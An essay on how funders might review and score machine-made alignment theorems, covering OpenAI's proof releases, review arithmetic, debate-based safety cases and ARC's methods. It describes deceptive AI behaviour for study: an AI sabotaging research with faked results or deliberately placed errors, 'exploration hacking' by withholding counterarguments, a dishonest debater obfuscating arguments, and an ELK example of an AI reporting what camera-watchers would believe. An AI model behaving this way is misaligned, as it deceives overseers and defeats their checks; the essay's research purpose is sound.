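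The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the whole approach, calling the release a demonstration of power, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, given how sceptical mathematicians are of AI. That would have postponed more than half of the main results but spared readers from hunting for simple errors in them.

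### What a checked proof left open about Yang–Mills

Even so, readers could not have learned from Lean checks how much the results mattered. OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, is an example. The company claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The committee of physicists that was withholding the manuscript has since released the Lean code and then, after much criticism, the manuscript.

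In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects that the Lean proof establishes a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. He says OpenAI did not prove them, but he does not claim that the Lean proof is wrong. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee, in assessing this part, mainly checks that the Lean statements match the English claims, and that its assessments of the more ambitious parts are highly incomplete.

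Woit is a fierce critic of OpenAI, and his judgement doesn't settle the physics. But his objection to the prize claim is easy to check because readers can compare the theorem with the problem's official description. A funder can prepare for the same situation in alignment by writing down, before any proofs arrive, what would not count as an answer.

### The same problem in alignment research

An automated assistant called Liz Lemma turns an alignment paper into a new formal paper in about half an hour. Running around the clock, it could write 336 papers a week. A specialist who needs one working day per paper can review five a week, so it would take about 67 specialists to keep up.

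Specialists can also judge a paper much more harshly than its appearance suggests. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes a Princeton-led test that gave AI agents research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering themselves and wrote up their results, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

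Those authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions. The test was also very small and concerned experimental research instead of theorems. Still, the agents' success at engineering did not carry over to the finished papers, and few alignment theorems will reach a reviewer who has already spent months on the same question.

### The arithmetic of review

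An accurate reviewer can still pass mostly irrelevant work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer recognizes 90% of the results that bear on an alignment problem and wrongly passes 10% of the rest. If 20 results in a batch of 100 are relevant, the reviewer would be expected to pass 18 relevant results and 8 irrelevant ones. If the batch has 1,000 results and still only 20 are relevant, the expected number of irrelevant results passed rises to 98.

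| | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant results that pass | 18 | 18 |
| Irrelevant results that pass | 8 | 98 |
| Relevant share of what passes | 69% | about 16% |

In general, if a share p of the batch is relevant, the reviewer recognizes a share s of the relevant results and wrongly passes a share f of the others, then the relevant share of what passes is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

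The larger batch has a smaller p because we assume that all 900 extra results are irrelevant. This is reasonable if machines have made proofs easy to produce and the people using them have put no more thought into what to prove. If the extra results were as good as the first hundred, the share would stay at 69%, and the reviewer would have ten times as much to read.

To get back to 69% with the larger batch, the reviewer would have to cut the share of irrelevant results they wrongly pass from 10% to 0.8%. Few people could improve that much, especially while reading ten times as fast.

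Adding a second reviewer works better. If a second reviewer, who is just as accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, reads the 116 results that passed, about 16 relevant and 10 irrelevant ones remain, and the relevant share rises to 62%. This takes 116 more readings and loses about two more relevant results. The second review adds very little if both reviewers make the same mistakes, as two copies of the same language model may well do.

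### Which checks to do first

Reviewers can save much more time by putting the checks in the right order. Suppose check A takes a minutes per result and rejects a share r of them, while check B takes b minutes and rejects a share s. Doing A first takes a + (1 − r)b minutes per result on average, because B is needed only for what survives A. Doing B first takes b + (1 − s)a. The first total is smaller exactly when

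a/r < b/s.

So the check that costs the fewest minutes per rejection should come first. Here is an example for 1,000 machine-made theorems about alignment, again with invented numbers:

| Check | Minutes per result | Share rejected | Minutes per rejection | Results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the proof and list its axioms | 1 | 20% | 5 | 800 |
| Test whether the statement is trivially true | 5 | 25% | 20 | 600 |
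| Ask which alignment problem it addresses and what decision it could change | 10 | 40% | 25 | 360 |
| Compare the formal statement with the claim in English | 60 | 30% | 200 | 252 |
| Look for an older theorem that implies it | 90 | 30% | 300 | 176 |
| Have an expert read it and audit its assumptions | 480 | – | – | – |

The first three checks take about 180 hours and remove 640 results. Having experts read everything would take 8,000 hours, while the whole process takes about 2,300. Expert reading still takes up about 60% of those 2,300 hours, though fewer than a fifth of the results reach that stage.

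The formula assumes that the checks are independent. In practice a bad theorem often fails several of them, so the later checks will reject fewer results than the table suggests. The best order may also change once a reviewer has real figures, so it makes sense to start with a trial batch of perhaps 50 results and record how long each check takes and how many results it rejects.

Early checks that can be wrong also shouldn't reject results automatically. A proof that doesn't compile can go straight back to its author, but a person should look at a statement with a suspiciously short proof before it is rejected, since Mei and Douglas's search for such proofs raised many false alarms. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the rejected results. If 2 out of 50 are relevant, then about 33 of the 824 rejected results probably were too.

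The October release suggests two more ways to reduce reviewers' work. One sign error invalidated three manuscripts, so it is better to start by checking the results that others depend on. If a submitter has grouped the results into families, the reviewer can begin with the main result in each. OpenAI's readers would then have started with 372 manuscripts instead of 722.

Some valuable work has no proof to compile, such as a proposed definition of honesty or a clear argument that a familiar question is badly posed. Reviewers should handle it outside this queue, or the first check will reject the work that alignment theory most needs.

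### Rules for people who submit machine-made theorems

Reviewers face pressure from ordinary AI-assisted papers as well as from large releases. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may be due to authors disclosing their AI use more often, but reviewers can expect a growing share of submissions to have taken very little human time.

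Limiting submissions makes authors do some of the selection themselves. In the example above, a result takes 2.3 hours to review on average, so a panel with 230 hours can handle 100. If ten groups apply, each can submit ten. The groups know their own work and can discard the weakest results faster than a stranger can. However, a limit on the number of theorems gives authors a reason to pack forty lemmas into one submission. It is therefore better to limit the review time for each submission and stop reading when that time runs out. Reviewers should also apply the limit to a whole laboratory, since its members could otherwise easily submit under several names.

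Authors should have to report how many problems they tried, which ones failed, who chose them, and roughly what the attempts cost. They should also have to report their models and prompts, as the advisory group requested, because other people need these to repeat the work. A reviewer usually can't tell whether an author has left out some failures. The surest remedy is for the funder to choose the problems in advance, as the mathematicians behind First Proof did, and to ask for an answer to each, including "no solution found".

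Finally, each submission needs a page, readable by a person, that states the claim in English, defines any new terms, lists the earlier results it depends on, and names a case in which the conclusion would be false without the assumptions. The third check in the table takes only ten minutes if this page is good. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases, and its edited paper on the zeta function suggests that it can write clearly when it thinks a result deserves the effort. For alignment theorems, a named person should also be willing to answer questions about the page, because a language model can write a fluent summary of a theorem that nobody understands.

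### Where checked but unread proofs should go

Even with such rules, reviewers will be left with many correct proofs that nobody has time to read. Lean users have argued about where to keep these proofs, under the name "sloplib". Mathlib relies on strict human review, and its volunteers could not read everything machines can now prove.

Lean Pool is one attempt at a solution. It accepts formal proofs that do not fit into Mathlib, and replaces human review with automatic style checks and a language model's judgement. Its entries may not leave any proofs unfinished, and its maintainers keep them working with the latest version of Mathlib. It currently holds 129 projects with about 900,000 lines of Lean, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is nearly 19 times as long.

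A proof stored in such a library may save someone a month of work later, even if nobody wants it today, and keeping it compatible with Mathlib is much easier than reconstructing it. Authors who can put their minor results in the library also have less reason to send them to journals or to Mathlib's volunteers.

The danger is definitions that no person has checked. In a library of unread alignment proofs, a careless definition of "honest" could spread through hundreds of results, just as the faulty proof rule could have spread through the logic textbook that Feng and colleagues translated.

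A reasonable compromise would be to let anyone add proofs, but to mark each definition as read or unread and have Lean list the unread ones that a theorem depends on. Someone who wanted to use the theorem would then know what to read first. Human readers would best spend their time on definitions that many theorems share, since checking one of them could clear hundreds of entries.

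## Scoring and funding theory by its bearing on alignment problems

A funder who stops counting theorems needs another way to compare grants. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has the most developed alternative. It sketches a safety case, the argument a developer would have to make before using a dangerous system, and looks for claims in it that nobody can support yet. It then tries to fund specialists to work on those claims, including complexity theorists and game theorists who have never worked on alignment. Under this approach, a theorem counts as progress if it provides the missing support for one of those claims.

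In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) presents the approach as a compromise. Experiments alone can't cover every situation in advance, and proving that a whole model always behaves safely seems too hard. Theorists can instead prove that a training method produces a safe system if training converges, while experimenters look for evidence that it has converged.

### A safety case built on debate

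The team's worked example is about debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger is sabotage, such as faked results. To argue that the system is safe, the developers would have to defend four claims:

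1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below some limit ε during deployment, because the developers keep training the system.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

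With the argument laid out this way, we can estimate how much a theorem would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a session has 1,000 actions and that successful sabotage takes 10 bad ones. If errors are independent and ε is 1%, the chance of at least 10 errors is about 54%. If ε is 0.1%, the chance is about one in nine million. A theorem that lowered the guaranteed error rate from 1% to 0.1% could therefore change whether anyone should use the system. Lowering it again to 0.01% would hardly matter, even if the proof were much harder.

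But a system trying to sabotage research would not make its errors at random. Over 1,000 sessions of 1,000 actions each, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 100 sessions completely. UK AISI acknowledges this weakness, and its learning-theory agenda includes the problem of restricting what a system can do when it errs.

### The gap that obfuscated arguments left

Claim 2 had a known gap. In most forms of debate, one side splits a claim into parts and the other picks a part to attack. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can split an argument so that nobody can find the false part. This *obfuscated arguments problem* appeared in experiments before anyone had a theory of it.

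*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is itself prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it isn't. But the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor x to find out which, and widely used encryption relies on that being infeasible. If it guesses, it will probably attack a true claim and lose.

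Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the honest debater's task. In their protocol, the *prover* still splits the claim, but the *estimator* only has to give a probability for each part. The prover must then choose a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low.

Suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can say that the original claim is false, that exactly one of the ten parts is false, and that each part is equally likely to be the false one. Each part then has a 90% probability of being true, and these estimates are consistent with one another. If the prover picks a part at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

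0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can profit only if it knows where the flaw is, and it doesn't, so obfuscating the argument no longer pays.

### What the theorem requires

The general theorem depends on how fragile an argument is. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. (Here ε is any small probability, not the error limit in the safety case.) Suppose we conclude that a drug works because four of six studies support it. If one of the four is wrong, the majority is gone. If each of the four is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has only a 25% chance of changing, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A six-step proof that needs every step has ρ = 6, the worst possible value for six parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could submit Lean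 proofs for mathematical claims and use their protocol for messier evidence.

Let d be the number of levels at which debaters split the argument. The theorem has two halves:

- An honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims, and whose argument is ρ-stable, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover that is right with probability P, some estimator holds the prover's average payoff to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. One can make η smaller by allowing a larger estimator.

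Together these mean that training rewards the prover for being right. The second half does not depend on stability, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but does not let a dishonest prover win.

Putting in numbers shows how far the theorem is from practice. Suppose every step is like the vote of six studies, with ρ = 4, and d is 5. To guarantee that the prover is right more than 95% of the time, the theorem requires the following:

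| Quantity | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| Least average payoff of an honest prover | 1/4,096 |
| Questions on which each main assumption may fail | 2.4 per million |
| Factor in the estimator's size bound for six subclaims (8⁶) | 262,144 |
| Factor in the same bound for accuracy (1/η²) | about 170 billion |

Each further subclaim multiplies the size bound by eight. A vote of 60 studies with the same two-thirds majority would still have ρ = 4, but its factor for the number of subclaims would be 8⁶⁰, or about 10⁵⁴. These bounds come from a proof that covers every possible prover, and a trained network may need far less. Even so, they show that a follow-up theorem removing the exponential growth with the number of subclaims would matter much more than one extending the present result to a new class of problems with the same growth.

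An earlier preprint of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three people who later became co-authors found that its main theorem was wrong and fixed it, but a theorem count would have been the same before and after the correction.

### What nobody has proved yet

The theorem strengthens the safety case in some places and leaves large gaps in others:

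| Claim | What the theorem adds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training reached an equilibrium | A small enough estimator exists | A reason to think that training finds it |
| Equilibrium answers are mostly correct | A proof, under its assumptions | Evidence that real arguments are stable and that human judges have no systematic bias |
| The error rate stays low in use | Nothing directly | Evidence that continued training corrects errors fast enough |
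| The remaining errors can't do much harm | Nothing directly | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage takes |

The gap in the first row is that the proof shows a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to train one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from uniform guesses and correct them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the true answers. They prove that a limited number of corrections is enough. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody can compute in practice, so developers couldn't train with this procedure and would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator.

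A model might also avoid strategies that training would reward, for instance by never using a good counterargument so that people don't learn about it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. They list several ideas for detecting it but say they don't know how to rule it out. They also have no evidence yet that real arguments are stable, and they conclude that the whole safety case is weak with current techniques.

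In the theorem, "correct" means the answer that people would reach if they judged every small piece of the full argument. If people share a bias, the theorem counts the biased answer as correct. A dishonest prover might also define a term differently from one subclaim to the next, which this protocol doesn't check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can reveal information they should have kept private.

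### How people could game a safety case

Someone who wants credit for a theorem could write a safety case with a gap that the theorem fills. Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case with prover-estimator debate in mind, and Irving worked on both papers. That is harmless here, because Barnes had described the obfuscated arguments problem five years earlier. A funder should be more suspicious if the gap is first described alongside the theorem.

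Authors can also close one gap by opening another. The debate theorem replaced a worry about obfuscation with a worry about stability, which is progress because researchers can study stability experimentally. In a bad case, the new assumption only renames the old problem, as with the "plain" models that by definition never behave strategically. Reviewers should therefore list the assumptions a theorem adds next to the gap it closes. They should also not let authors split one gap into forty, since counting those smaller gaps would have the same flaws as counting theorems.

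A harder problem is that a safety case may omit a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have borrowed the term from safety-critical industries without enough of the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it. If that is right, a theorem could close every gap listed in a safety case and still leave an unlisted hazard unaddressed. Buhl and colleagues sketched a case for systems that don't exist yet, which partly answers the objection, but only if someone keeps updating the case with new hazards.

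### Counterexamples and baselines at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano runs, tests ideas before anyone has proved anything about them. One person proposes a training method, and another looks for a plausible story in which it fails. If they find one, they change the method or drop it.

ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* goes through many rounds of proposal and counterexample. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The first proposal is to train the AI to answer questions about the diamond in cases where people know the answer. The counterexample is an AI that learns to say whatever someone watching the camera would believe. It gives the same answers as a truthful AI in all the training cases, so it gets the same reward. But if a thief replaces the diamond and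 fools the camera, the AI will say the diamond is safe.

This method rewards people for discarding bad ideas early, and it takes almost no resources to run. It may also discard proposals that would work on every system anyone builds, because a single story of how a proposal could fail is enough to reject it. ARC accepts this risk because it wants methods that people could trust on systems too capable to test safely. A proposer can game the process by staying vague to escape counterexamples, and a critic can game it by inventing a stranger story, so someone has to insist on a definite proposal and judge whether the story is plausible.

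ARC has since added a numerical test. If a theory explains how a network works, it should predict the network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computing. This is possible for a simple program that raises an alarm only if 30 coin tosses all come up heads. A million random runs will almost certainly produce no alarm, so sampling suggests a probability of zero, but someone who reads the program can work out that the probability is 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

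Results on real networks are harder to interpret, because whether a theory-based method looks successful depends on the baseline. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular rare words. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than plain sampling, but searching for inputs likely to trigger the rare word worked better still. In a 2025 progress update, ARC's Eric Neyman described outperforming random sampling as the organization's new focus. Researchers could game such a test by choosing a weak baseline or a convenient network, so the funder should have somebody else choose both.

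I think this is the most useful of these proposals when the work is on understanding networks, because a theorist's work can fail the test. It is less useful for work on debate or shutdown, where there is often no quantity to sample.

### Questions for authors and ratings made in advance

In an older and cheaper proposal, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika drew up questions for researchers to answer about their own work in an appendix. Researchers would have to explain how the work might reduce existential risk, which hazards it would affect, and in what future scenario it could prevent a large loss of life. They would also have to disclose whether their findings relied on strong theoretical assumptions and how the work might speed up general AI capabilities.

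Authors do better on these questions if they have thought about use before they start. But a fluent writer can invent a scenario for nearly any theorem, and a language model can now do it in seconds. An author could write a different story about a machine refusing to shut down for each of a hundred variants of the off-switch inequality. The question about capabilities has remained more useful. A theory of how networks learn could help people train safer models, or just help them train more powerful ones faster, and few of the other proposals would require an author to mention that second possibility.

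Another way to keep people from overstating a result's importance is to rate the problem before anyone solves it. Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. One came from Will Brian, who had conjectured the answer with Paul Larson in 2019 and had tried several times since to solve it. He rated it "Moderately Interesting". He expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal and fairly likely to raise new questions.

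GPT-5.4 Pro then solved it, and according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian's plans for the solution matched his earlier assessment. At least two other companies' models could also solve it some of the time. The problem had become much easier to solve, but its rating did not change. This stability is the main advantage of rating a problem in advance, since people tend to dismiss easy solutions and overpraise difficult ones.

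Someone could game an advance rating by submitting a problem they have already solved, or by rating a problem highly because they hope to solve it next. To prevent this, a funder could ask two people who won't compete for the grant to rate each problem, and lock the ratings before work begins. The raters should score each problem's usefulness for alignment separately from its interest to mathematicians. Brian's rating is only one case, so it doesn't show that mathematicians are generally good at rating problems in advance.

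### Work that closes no gap

Researchers in *agent foundations* would object that all of this comes too early. They study basic questions, such as how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky defended such work in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue about people who want to reach the moon before anyone understands gravity. One researcher studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. When a critic complains that nobody plans to build such a cannon, the researcher replies that people who can't solve even this case are too confused to aim a rocket.

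Critics reply that agent foundations researchers have had years to produce predictions testable on trained models, and haven't. Even Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving and others founded to pursue alignment theory on a large scale, says that no theory nonprofit has yet affected how developers build frontier systems. It still wants to work with agent foundations, in the hope that people can apply some of the ideas to language models sooner than the researchers behind them expected.

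A commenter on UK AISI's agenda made the objection more specific, arguing that only some notions are small enough to define before they are used. Others, such as "systematic human error", may grow to include most of the alignment problem, and nobody can define those in advance. A member of the team replied with a narrower problem, in which theorists assume that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions and design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever that many errors could change the answer. This leaves out much of what the commenter meant, but theorists could start work on it immediately.

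I would give conceptual work its own budget and require a less direct link to alignment problems. Applicants could name a gap that nobody can yet state properly, rather than one their work would close. Honesty is a good example. Debate theorems currently aim for correct answers, which is a stricter requirement than honesty because an honest system may be mistaken. UK AISI thinks a good definition of honesty could allow theorists to weaken the stability and computing requirements. That would be a purely conceptual advance, and people who work on debate could use it immediately.

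Negative results cause a similar difficulty because they usually open gaps. Barnes's discovery made the argument for debate look worse, but without it theorists might still be trying to prove that the older protocols work. A funder can value a negative result by the work it redirects. For example, ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is roughly that if a circuit has a property too unlikely to arise by chance, there is a short explanation that a program can check. UK AISI lists it among the problems it would like settled. A disproof would close no gap in a safety case, but people at ARC would learn that the explanations they want may not exist.

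### The dispute over metrics

Some people doubt that the field should have progress metrics at all. They argued about it in August 2025 in the comments on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025). In alignment auditing, researchers search a model for hidden goals or bad habits. Marks proposed measuring progress by the success rate of AI agents that do the searching. Researchers would train models with hidden flaws, give the agents different tools, and count a tool as progress if it helped the agents find more flaws.

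Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, saying that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics". He argued that the greatest advances in science replace the terms in which people measure progress. Before Darwin, nobody could have listed the biological problems that evolution would solve. Ngo wanted junior researchers to try to understand alignment better than anyone else, instead of optimizing proxies that others had designed.

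Marks agreed with that sentence. He said he was not calling for metrics in general, only for one he had thought about for a long time, and that Ngo should explain what was wrong with it. He also argued that someone who claims an insight can show it is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve, as physicists did with the atomic bomb.

Others criticized the metric itself. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous ones. Fabien Roger thought that a method usually either finds a given flaw or doesn't, so small gains in the success rate would mean little. Marks already accepted that the tests were not ready. The field had one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. He estimated that it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, but guessed that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

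A theorem count fails the standard that Marks and Ngo share, because people can raise it without learning anything about alignment. Counting closed gaps is better, but could become just as bad if theorists chose gaps because they were easy to close. Ngo's argument is strongest for large conceptual advances, which no one could have listed as gaps in advance. It is less useful to a funder with 80 applications and money for ten. That funder will use some standard, written or not, and applicants can at least object to a written one.

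### A scoring sheet

Here is a short sheet that a reviewer could fill in for one result:

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who named the gap, and when? | Nobody has | The authors, or someone else afterwards | Someone else, beforehand |
| How much of the gap did the result settle? | None | Part, or it opened a smaller gap | All, or it showed that nobody can close it |
| Do its assumptions hold for a named system? | One that matters is false | Untested | Yes, or nearly |
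| Does it beat the best existing method at the same cost? | No | In some cases | In most cases |
| Is it new? | It restates a known result | It extends one slightly | Yes |

The third question requires an assumption audit, and the last a search for older theorems.

This scoring method is easy to try on the prover-estimator theorem. For comparison, here is an invented minor theorem about the same safety case. If three judges decide the final question of a debate by majority vote, and each is independently wrong with probability e, then the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is less than e whenever e is between 0 and 50%. For example, if each judge is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

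| Question | Prover-estimator theorem | Three-judge theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Gap named beforehand | 2 | 2 |
| Gap settled | 1 | 0 |
| Assumptions hold | 1 | 0 |
| Beats existing methods | 1 | 0 |
| New | 2 | 0 |

The debate theorem scores 2 for naming because of Barnes, 1 for the gap because stability replaced obfuscation, and 1 for its assumptions because nobody has tested stability on realistic arguments. It improves on earlier protocols only when an argument is much more stable than expected from its number of parts.

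The three-judge theorem also gets 2 for naming, since Buhl and colleagues say that the quality of human judgement is one of the hardest parts of their case. But they expect random errors to average out during training, and worry about errors that people share. If all three judges fall for the same trick, the majority is wrong as often as each of them. The theorem assumes that judges err independently, so it doesn't cover these shared errors. It is also a special case of the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, and people can already take a majority vote of three judges without it.

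I would not add up the scores. A total would let the three-judge theorem keep two points for mentioning the right topic, and applicants would soon learn which points are easy to get. If the second row is 0, the reviewer can stop, unless the work belongs in the conceptual budget. Two reviewers should fill in the sheet separately, and where they disagree, the funder should read their reasons before looking at the scores.

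### What to ask for in place of a count

Before awarding money, a funder should ask applicants to name the claim they hope to settle, taken from a safety case or problem list that they did not write. Applicants should also say what developers could do differently if the claim is true, and what developers should stop doing if it is false. A negative result then also counts as a success, because the applicant planned for it.

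When the grant ends, the funder should ask for at most three results, however many the group proved. Each should come with a sheet that an outsider has filled in and a list of any assumptions the result added. The group can put its other theorems in a shared library, but they should not affect the next grant.

Funding work on the gaps in only one safety case would also be a mistake. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November, that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If debate fails for a reason nobody has listed, every theorem that supports only debate loses most of its value. Results that several approaches could use, such as a test for exploration hacking, are safer to fund.

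Large funders already attach conditions to their money. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. These conditions are sensible for a new organization, which can hardly promise theorems in its first year, but they track the resources it uses rather than what it learns. For a later grant, the funder could make a similar share depend on an outside review of which gaps have closed, which have opened and which approaches the group has abandoned.

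Two years later, the funder should ask the people the work was meant to help. For the debate theorem, these are the experimenters who train language models with debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested features for them to try, such as letting the prover choose where to continue the argument and checking the estimator's probabilities for consistency between rounds. The funder can ask whether anyone tried these features, whether they helped, and if not, which assumption of the theorem failed.
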